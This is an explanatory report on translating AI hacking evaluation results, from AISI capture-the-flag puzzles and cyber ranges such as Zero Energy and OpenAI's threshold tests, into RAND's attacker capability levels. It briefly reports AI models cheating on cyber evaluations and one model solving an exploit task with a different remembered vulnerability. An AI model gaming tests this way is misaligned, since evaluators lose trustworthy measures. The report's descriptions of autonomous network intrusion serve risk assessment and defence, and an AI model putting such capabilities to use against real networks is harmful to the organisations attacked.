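# Translating AI Hacking Test Results into Attacker Capability Levels

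## What are the five attacker levels, and why compare AI test results with them?

An offensive cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can break into computer systems. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the companies that develop the models run these tests, and usually report the share of tasks solved. People who defend computer systems need a different measure, because they have to decide which attackers to keep out, from a hobbyist to a foreign intelligence service, and pay for protection to match. For AI companies worried about theft, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, sorts attacks into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5.

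Two test results from 2026 are of very little use to a bank's security team. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released only to a restricted group. The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers 50 hacking challenges from the testing company Irregular and sums up the model's offensive ability as "competent but clearly bounded". The security team instead wants to know whether the amateurs it already repels will soon attack like professionals, or whether the criminal groups it fears will attack more often.

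In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that evaluators routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated or specify them inconsistently, which makes results hard to interpret and compare. RAND's levels describe what goes into an attack, such as people, skill, time and money, while a test score describes what comes out, such as puzzles solved or steps completed. To translate a score into a level, an analyst has to estimate what a human team would have needed to produce the same output. Translation methods differ mainly in how they make that estimate.

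In May 2026, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quoted AISI's view that its evidence does not show when AI will reach specific capability thresholds. The question is still somewhat urgent because AI developers increasingly report that attackers, some with links to states, use their models in cyber operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

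### RAND's five levels

Nevo and colleagues built the scale to help AI developers protect model weights, the learned parameters that hold a model's abilities. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. Developers had begun to publish policies promising stronger security for more dangerous models, and they often defined the required security by the attackers it should stop. But they had no shared description of what each kind of attacker could do. The RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, then defined each level by comparing an operation with a reference team. The table summarizes these definitions and lists the matching security level (SL) in the last column.

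| Level | People and expertise | Duration | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure | Prior access to the target | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure | None | SL2: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
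| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced information security professionals; or an insider with far less expertise and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major existing attack infrastructure | None for outside groups; significant for insiders | SL3: can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Not specified | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations by these institutions |
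| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, built over decades, plus state resources as in OC4 | Access developed over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

The titles are only illustrations, and where a title and a definition conflict, the definition applies. Each definition covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" its reference team. So an operation belongs to OC3 if it is about as capable as ten experienced professionals working for several months, whether or not ten people took part. This wording makes it possible to place an AI-assisted attack on the scale, since one person with a good enough model may be comparable to ten people without one.

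The steps between levels are uneven. The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. The headcount is one at OC1 and OC2, then grows tenfold with each level. A model whose test scores rise steadily would therefore not move up the levels at a steady rate.

Each security level has a benchmark list of defensive measures. SL1 includes multifactor authentication and access logs. A defender at SL3 has to assume that attackers may be insiders or may have zero-days, which are software vulnerabilities the maker does not yet know about. SL4 adds isolated storage for the weights and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. The experts also scored how feasible 38 ways of stealing weights are at each level, and those scores helped determine which measures each level includes.

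The security level definitions use the word "likely" without giving a probability for the system as a whole, and SL5 uses the still weaker "could plausibly be claimed". Dean (2025) adopted a stricter definition for his own purposes in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. Under his definition, a system has a given level if it has a 95% chance of defeating an operation of the matching capacity that tries to steal frontier weights in under two months. RAND has kept the looser wording. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted both sets of definitions when it extended the framework from weights to research know-how.

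### What the scale measures

Attackers differ in funding, expertise, numbers, infrastructure and prior access, and an attacker with more of one may not have more of the others. Nevo and colleagues combined these factors into a single scale because it permits rough comparison. As a result, OC3 includes dissimilar attackers, such as a ten-person crime group and a disgruntled researcher who has little money and less hacking expertise but can already log in. They share a level because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the specific measures only partly overlap.

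Combining several ingredients into one level matters a lot for AI because a model can supply skill and working hours but not, by itself, an employee's badge, access that an agency has cultivated for decades, or a government that provides legal cover. The same model might therefore resemble OC3 in expertise and OC1 in everything else, and the scale has no rule for averaging the two. Zhang instead rates an attacker separately on technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time. He wants evaluators to fix these ratings before a test begins, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial. Separate ratings describe the attacker better but lack the single number that makes RAND's scale easy to use.

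Each level also includes the capacities of every level below it. That is a natural assumption for human organisations, since an agency that can intercept a country's communications can presumably also send a phishing email. It is riskier for AI models, which can fail at easier tasks while succeeding at harder ones. When AISI recorded Mythos Preview's 73% on expert-level puzzles, the model also failed to finish a simulated attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network and never reached the industrial part. By May 2026 it had completed that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, Help Net Security reported. The hardest task a model like this can do may be well above the level it can fill reliably.

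The scale classifies operations, not people or tools. An experienced hacker who launches the same attack against the whole internet is running an OC1 operation, and a capable group runs an OC2 operation when it goes after a low-priority target. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 for a handful. Calling a model "OC3" is therefore shorthand at best. The level applies to the whole operation, in which someone has to point the model at a target, pay for its computing time, give it servers to attack from and perhaps step in when it gets stuck.

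A successful break-in is also poor evidence of an attacker's level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who judged that even OC1 attackers could steal research know-how by several routes, including exposed passwords and misconfigured systems, because these succeed through the defender's mistakes. An AI model that gets into a badly run network has shown that it can do what an amateur could do there, and showing that it can do more requires a target that would have stopped an amateur.

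### How testers measure hacking ability

A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking puzzle. The tester hides a string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model has to find the weakness and exploit it to recover the string. AISI sorts its puzzles into four grades, from technical non-expert to expert. On the two harder grades it runs each model five times with a budget of up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The score is the average success rate in each grade. Such tasks are easy to mark and to repeat, but they mostly test one skill at a time; 40 of the 50 challenges in the Beam evaluation come from a set that isolates individual skills by design. The grade names can also mislead. "Expert" says how hard the puzzle is for a person. It says nothing of the team, the money or the servers that a real operation would need,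 which is what RAND's levels are about. (Quizzes on security knowledge, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists as a separate type of evaluation, are further still from an operation.)

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the attacker must chain many steps to reach a goal. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that AISI moved towards building its own ranges because public puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly. One of these ranges is The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database by scouting the network, exploiting weaknesses, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine. The task has 32 steps, which the testers group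 into nine milestones. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Analysts often label such steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques.

Ranges are much closer to a real operation than puzzles are, and their results show both how many steps the model completed on average and how often it reached the end. These results still don't translate directly into an OC level, for two reasons. The test starts after the attacker has got into the network, whereas RAND's definitions give OC1, OC2 and the outside groups in OC3 no prior access. AISI also acknowledges that its ranges have no active defenders and don't penalize the model for setting off alarms, but a ten-person crime group has to worry about both.

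Uplift is how much better an attacker does with AI than the same attacker does without it. Uplift trials usually measure this by randomly assigning participants to work with or without a model and comparing the groups. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a trial of this type, which AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges, and the researchers were interested in attackers below expert level. Unlike puzzles and ranges, a trial provides a human baseline measured under the same conditions. But trials are slow, and by the time the researchers have recruited people, run the sessions and analysed the data, the model tested may be a generation old.

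All of these tests depend on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with tools, prompts and budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside groups, by adding supporting software, have reportedly got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had measured. A score therefore depends partly on the tester's effort, and an attacker may put in more or less effort than the tester did.

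### Three different claims

A statement that maps a model to an attacker level can mean at least three things. Each meaning requires different evidence and leads defenders to different decisions, so it helps to name each one.

The autonomy claim is that the model alone performs like an operation at level n. Suppose a man with no security training gives a model the name of a furniture retailer, a rented server and $3,000 of computing credit, and asks for the customer database. Two weeks later, the model has found a flaw in the retailer's login page and gone from there to the database without help. A freelance professional might have needed several weeks and a similar sum for the same job, so this looks like OC2 work. One success isn't enough to support the claim, which needs a decent success rate over many comparable targets. Puzzles and ranges are the natural evidence, since the model works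 alone in both. Dean made an early attempt to express such evidence in people and time, which are also RAND's units. His "top-hacker-equivalents" measure is the size of the team of top professionals that an AI could replace on 95% of tasks of a given length, at lower cost or greater speed.

The uplift claim is that the model lifts a person from level m to level n. Suppose a student can run published attack tools against old software but doesn't know what to do when they fail. She is at OC1. With a chatbot that explains the error messages and repairs the code, she spends three weeks getting into a dental chain's billing system, a job that normally requires a professional. If she could not have done this without the chatbot, the model has lifted her from OC1 to OC2, but that condition is hard to establish. If she could have done it with a search engine and a patient friend, there was no uplift,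 however useful she found the chatbot. The claim therefore needs a comparison group. It also needs a value for m, not only n, because a model might raise amateurs a long way and do almost nothing for a state agency that already employs better hackers than the model.

The volume claim is that the model lets attackers at level n run more operations without raising their level. Suppose a ransomware gang at OC3 runs four campaigns a year because only two of its members can write the malware, and an AI model that does most of the writing lets it run twelve. Each campaign is as capable as before, so a company facing any one of them needs no better defence. But if every campaign targeted the same company, with an independent 5% chance of success each time, tripling the campaigns would raise the chance of at least one break-in that year from about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴) to about 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). Nevo and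 colleagues note that their feasibility scores refer to single operations, and that the chance of at least one success is higher with many attempts.

The volume claim may matter most for the worst outcomes. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers expected most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove bottlenecks and scale up their operations. If they are right, a mapping that gives only a level will miss much of the danger, because these attackers are already at a high level and stay there while AI helps them do more.

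If a model alone performs like OC2, then anyone who can obtain it, run it and get past its refusals can mount an OC2 operation, so an autonomous model also provides uplift. A model can provide uplift without being autonomous, though, as in the example, where the student did much of the work herself. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the connection. Participants in RAND's earlier trial had struggled even with AI chatbots, and their uplift was not statistically significant. The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running two 2026 models. It solved each capture-the-flag challenge in under an hour with little guidance, at a total cost of less than $20. This is not a clean comparison of people and machines, because both the models and the way of using them had changed since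 the trial. It does suggest that an uplift result can become outdated as soon as the model no longer needs the person's help.

Neither result measures the volume of attacks. An analyst estimating that would need to know what limits the number of attacks today, and that limit may have little to do with hacking. For example, a gang that can launder only four ransoms a year gains nothing from a model that could break into twelve companies.

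## What have government tests of AI hacking found?

The model works alone in AISI's puzzles and ranges, so the results are mainly evidence about the autonomy claim. The tests run from puzzles set at a data analyst's level to a hardened company network. AISI did not expect any model released in 2026 to break into that network, but two models did.

### Puzzles graded by human experience

AISI's puzzles cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites, breaking cryptography, and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Each puzzle has one of four grades, based on the experience a person would need to solve it. AISI describes people at the lowest grade, technical non-expert, as novices with some technical skill but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Apprentice tasks require less than a year's experience in the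 field and expert tasks require more than ten years, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The remaining grade is between apprentice and expert.

At least one official account misstates the top grade. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release about the same findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, refers to an expert task that needs "up to 10 years of experience". Read literally, that would include a task someone could manage after two years. AISI's own definition sets a minimum amount of experience, which is a much stronger claim about the models that pass.

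Models have improved quickly on these grades. According to the press release, their success rate on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. In 2025 a model completed an expert task for the first time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview averaged 73% on that grade. At the end of April AISI published results for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, which averaged 71.4% on the hardest puzzles against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. AISI had given a higher figure for Mythos Preview a few weeks before, so the set of puzzles had probably changed. The gap between the two models is under three percentage points, which is small enough to treat them as equals. GPT-5.5 also finished one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, which AISI thought could take a human expert about 12 hours.

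These percentages should not all be joined into one curve, because AISI has changed how much text a model may read and write per attempt. The April 2026 tests allowed up to 50 million tokens on the harder grades. A July 2026 comparison of models on 70 puzzles allowed five attempts at each, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A model that reaches the cap halfway through a promising attack scores the same as one that made no progress. In other work from mid-2026, AISI found that raising the caps changes models' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and how fast the frontier appears to move. Some of the apparent progress between early and late scores may therefore come from changes in the token limit.

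The direction of travel is not really in doubt, though. AISI also expresses these results as a time horizon, which in February 2026 it estimated was doubling every 4.7 months, as Help Net Security reported. The expert grade went from a first success to a clear majority of successes in little more than a year, and a test that the best models mostly pass can no longer separate them very well. (AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so not every solved puzzle reflects hacking skill.)

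### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Ranges are harder because a model has to get every stage of an attack right. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulations, also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a May 2026 news report. By then AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished it in 6 of 10.

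The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, the industrial control simulation that its predecessor had failed to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower has only seven steps, but no model had finished it before, while two had finished a range with 32 steps. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. The testers decide how to divide an attack into steps, and a single step against unfamiliar industrial equipment may be harder than a dozen routine ones in an office network.

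Over a long chain of steps, small differences in reliability also become large differences in completion rate. If a model has the same chance *p* of getting through each of the 32 steps, and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing is *p*³². A model that finishes 30% of the time needs a *p* of about 96.3%, and one that finishes 60% of the time needs about 98.4%. Doubling the completion rate therefore takes an improvement of only about two percentage points per step. In real attempts, a model can retry a failed step or get stuck on a particular one, but this effect may help explain why models can go from never completing a range to completing it regularly within a few months.

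Ten attempts are also a very small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 3 successes against 6 in about a quarter of such comparisons. The results show that these models can complete the attack, but they don't establish the dependable success rate that a security planner needs to know what an attacker can count on.

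AISI describes The Last Ones as a small, weakly defended company network. Its designers also built in a route to the goal, so there is always one for a model to find. AISI set out to build ranges that give the attacker neither of these advantages.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from the hardest range it had built so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months on the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

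Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on cyber defence, helped review the security architecture. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which draws on AISI's technical report, describes three separate Active Directory forests, for corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft software that many companies use to manage accounts and permissions. A forest is a self-contained installation with its own administrators, so taking over one does not automatically give an attacker control of another. The defences include single sign-on, a workstation reserved for privileged administration, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and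 endpoint protection (software on each machine that looks for malicious activity).

AISI planted no route to the goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC's reviewers did not find a complete one in the design either. Their review offers a partial comparison with human experts, but checking a design is different from attacking the finished network. It also provides no estimate of how long a skilled team would have needed to break in.

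Each model began on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. It could reach the network but had no login details for any of the company's domains. Its task was to gain administrator control of the research domain's Windows systems, which meant obtaining the NT hash of the built-in Administrator account. An NT hash is the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password, and an attacker who has it can often log in without learning the password. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this objective and no internet access, so they could not look up techniques or download tools.

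Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens, and cost $168. The median for GPT-6 Astra was 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

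These results support a much firmer conclusion than those from the earlier ranges. If the runs are independent, 12 successes out of 12 imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above roughly 78% on this range. Three out of ten is compatible with a rate from about 7% to 65%. Diario TI dates the GPT-6.2 Astra tests to 10–13 November. Twelve runs with a median of 15.4 hours do not fit into four days one after another, so AISI must have run several at once. An attacker with enough computing credit could do the same, so the result is also relevant to the volume claim.

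According to AISI, the models got into the hardened services by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, combining what they had learned on different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. The work drew on protocol analysis, operating system internals and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges. Nothing in these accounts suggests methods years ahead of the public state of the art, which RAND's definitions reserve for OC5. But a model that can devise a technique for a particular system is doing more than an amateur who runs published tools.

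### What made Zero Energy easier or harder than a real network

The most awkward caveat is that the models could skip the first stage AISI had intended, which was to start outside and take over some externally reachable machines. A misconfigured router let them fake connections that seemed to come from inside the range, and so reach protected internal services and domain controllers (the servers that run Active Directory) directly from the Kali machine. AISI calls this "a position of assumed compromise", a phrase security testers use for exercises that begin as though an attacker has already got in.

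The mistake weakens the result as evidence of an attack from outside, since it let the models skip a stage that can stop a real intruder. It affects the rest of the finding less, because the models still had no credentials when they reached the internal systems and still had to defeat the hardened services. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same faulty router and made no progress. Real networks also contain configuration errors, including ones that survive expert review, as this one did. AISI plans to fix the router and test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, which should separate the ability to get in from the ability to move around afterwards.

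AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for all the tests. Customers who use these models through OpenAI have to get past refusals and monitoring, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer can do with them.

The network had automatic endpoint protection, but no human or AI was doing the job of a security operations centre, the team that watches for intrusions and responds to them. A real team might have noticed forged connections or a burst of failed experiments and taken the machines offline. The range therefore cannot show whether the models could evade such a team or finish before it reacted.

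AISI also turned off Windows virtualization-based security because it did not work well on simulated machines. This feature includes Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets in a protected area of memory so that an intruder on the machine cannot easily read them. Intruders often use stolen credentials to move from one machine to the next, so turning the feature off may have removed a serious obstacle. The systems also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

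It is less clear whether other differences from a real company made the test easier or harder. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, with no cloud identity provider, which AISI concedes is unusual today. A model that has only practised on networks like this one might struggle with cloud services. But the network also had no real users who might click on malicious links, and none of the forgotten, outdated systems that build up in a large organisation, both of which greatly help attackers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

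The goal was also narrow, since a run ended once the model had the administrator's password hash. A thief would still have to find the research files and copy them out, and an extortionist would have to encrypt or destroy something and then collect the money. Administrative control makes these steps much easier, but AISI did not test them.

AISI regards the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, because better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy offers no direct evidence for the uplift claim. Zero Energy also does not cover models from other developers, which AISI expects to test later.

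### The NCSC's warning

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned in a response published alongside the results that they do not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK enterprise networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

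Haigh's statement puts a test result into practical terms without using attacker levels. He combined what the models did in the range with what the NCSC knows about real networks to make a claim about how many organisations are exposed. He did not say how large that share is or what sort of human attacker could already break into the same networks. An OC1 amateur might already be able to get into most of them, in which case the models would mainly increase the number of attacks. If the networks had been safe from everyone below OC3, the finding would be far more serious.

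Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. His advice included taking unnecessary services off the internet, patching vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, monitoring continuously, and replacing or disconnecting exposed systems that cannot be scanned, patched or monitored. He acknowledged that none of this is new, but the run times are a reason to act quickly. According to Diario TI, he also said that such attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run that started at 6 p.m. would end at about 9 a.m. the next day, before a team that works only office hours had read its alerts.

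He also expected openly downloadable models to reach a similar level during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they lag the frontier by four to six months. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in mid-November 2026, so with that lag, comparable open models would arrive between mid-March and mid-May 2027. Once attackers have the weights, AISI's tests with safeguards off fairly represent the models they can use.

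AISI's measurements partly support the forecast. In its July 2026 comparison on the graded puzzles, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. Across the open models it tested, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It is less certain that the same lag will hold for a task like Zero Energy, which requires long stretches of original work.

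### Tests by the US government

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models for cyber ability, sometimes together with AISI. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. In July 2026 they published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that it trailed the leading closed US models on cyber capability.

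That finding ranks Kimi K3 among other models but does not match it to a level of human skill or a type of attacker. A government can use such a ranking to follow a technological race, but a defender can learn from it only after someone has placed at least one of the other models on a scale of human skill.

### Why AISI's grades are not attacker levels

AISI's grades don't line up with RAND's levels, so apprentice can't simply be matched to OC1 or expert to OC3. AISI's scale starts lower, with a data analyst who knows little about security, while RAND's OC1 attacker has at least some limited professional expertise in it. AISI's scale also ends much lower. All four grades describe what one person would need to know, but RAND's reference team of outside attackers is one person only at OC1 and OC2. At OC3 it is ten people, so even a specialist with twenty years' experience doesn't match that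 level alone.

The experience an operation requires is also a poor guide to its length. The Last Ones represents about 20 hours of expert work, or less than three working days. Its duration alone would fit OC1, which allows several days, but few amateurs could complete it. The reverse-engineering task that GPT-5.5 solved in ten minutes would take an expert a day and a half and require no team, no servers to attack from and hardly any money. An analyst could assign either task to a different level depending on which column of RAND's table they considered first.

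AISI specified the strength of the defence in Zero Energy, so its results might translate more directly into attacker levels if someone first rated the range on RAND's scale. A model that regularly broke into a true SL3 system would be outperforming most OC3 operations. But the range would be hard to rate, because RAND's security levels apply to the system as a whole, and a network with hardened servers, a faulty router and nobody monitoring it is strong in some respects and weak in others.

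AISI's researchers said the Zero Energy findings supported the conclusion that both Astra models meet OpenAI's formal "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, according to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). That threshold concerns whether a model can independently develop and carry out new attack strategies against protected targets. It doesn't specify the size or resources of an equivalent human operation.

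## Which attackers do AI developers' danger thresholds refer to?

AI developers' safety policies tie stronger safeguards to thresholds in a model's abilities, such as OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. Most thresholds describe what the model can do or how much harm might follow, rather than which attackers the developer fears.

### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind define the danger

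OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. It reaches Critical if it can use tools to develop, without human intervention, "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A model also reaches Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

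High therefore mainly concerns volume and autonomy, while Critical concerns only autonomy. Neither definition names a human attacker, though Zhang found references elsewhere in the document to "unilateral actors" and "professional hackers". The wording of High also resembles OpenAI researchers' worry that advanced attackers would use AI to remove bottlenecks, so OpenAI may have had fairly capable attackers in mind. OpenAI makes an uplift claim in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines cyber risk to include lowering "the barriers to entry for malicious actors".

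*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High threshold vague and warns that AI might massively strengthen human hackers before it automates their work. OpenAI's definition can cover this case because it gives automation only as an example of how a model might remove bottlenecks. But a company that tests mainly for automation could still miss how much a model helps human hackers.

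Anthropic's definition as of January 2026 covers a model that can "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". "Enhance" suggests uplift and "automate" suggests autonomy, so a model could cross the threshold either way. The definition doesn't mention an attacker, and Zhang found no description of a cyber attacker in the April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy either. The same policy does describe the people who might misuse a model to make biological or chemical weapons, from individuals with an undergraduate science degree to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams".

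Google DeepMind's threshold is "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on how often attacks happen and how bad they are, so a model that only increased the number of attacks might also meet the threshold. The definition doesn't specify an attacker, but Zhang found "well-resourced state actors" in the framework's cyber material and a reference to RAND's OC3 in its discussion of chemical and biological weapons. Google argued there that the people who would gain most from a model's help with such weapons were unlikely to have an OC3 group's ability to steal the model. It used RAND's scale as RAND intended, to describe who could steal a model, and not to describe who might misuse one for hacking.

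None of the three companies' definitions includes a test score. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three belong, lists some of the public benchmarks the companies cite. Anthropic cites two security benchmarks, CyberGym and Cybench, and OpenAI cites CVE-Bench. All three cite SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in ordinary software. It is the only benchmark listed for Google DeepMind, but the list is incomplete, and the company's researchers have separately studied how AI changes the cost of an attack.

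### Agreement and vagueness across the industry

The Forum sees an emerging consensus on two dangers: models that help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks alone. The definitions it quotes from six companies only weakly support a consensus on the first danger, because only Amazon's and Microsoft's mention the attacker's skill. Amazon refers to a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. Microsoft's Critical level covers both a low-skilled person who can exploit major vulnerabilities and a "well-resourced and expert actor" who can attack hardened targets in new ways. A defender told only that a model is Critical would not know which of these attackers to prepare for.

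The companies agree more closely on zero-days. The Forum found that nearly every company treats the ability to discover them as a major sign of danger. Several also refer to well-protected targets, but they mean different things by that. Meta gives the example of a corporate network with all patches installed and multifactor authentication, while OpenAI writes only "reasonably hardened". The Forum also notes that nobody has settled what counts as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, so developers must rely on judgement.

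According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' policies generally do not discuss how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use AI, even though such groups may be able to do the most harm. The Forum suggests that these groups may gain less from AI tools at first and may pay more attention to international norms. Those are plausible reasons to worry about them less, but the omission leaves OC4 and OC5 almost uncovered. The Forum also does not settle whether a small gain for thousands of novices should count in the same way as a large gain for one group.

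*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley, found that industry thresholds typically lack a specific threat model, meaning an account of who would attack what, and how. Many also rely only on capability benchmarks. The paper calls for numerical thresholds and proposes Bayesian networks, which combine probabilities from several kinds of evidence, as a way to produce them.

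One partial exception is Magic, a smaller AI developer. Zhang quotes its 2024 policy as describing an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who, given three months and $1 million of computing, has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. RAND defines its levels in nearly the same units, but the skill and headcount of Magic's attacker suggest OC1, while the time and money suggest OC3.

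### How OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra was Critical

OpenAI's earlier decisions relied partly on hacking puzzles. GPT-5 scored 27% on one capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though each new model might reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. By September it had retired its internal capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench because recent models scored too well for the results to be informative.

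OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. Later that month, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules. But OpenAI applied the same two conditions as before when it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

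The first piece of evidence was ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives the vulnerable source code and a short description of the bug and the fix, and has to write an exploit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the grader checks for 16 signs of progress, up to running any code the attacker chooses. Astra got five attempts at each vulnerability, with one complete success enough for full marks, and scored 100%.

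OpenAI suspected that this score was too high. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given and succeeded by exploiting a different published one from memory. The test also covers known vulnerabilities, whereas the first Critical condition requires the model to find unknown ones. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

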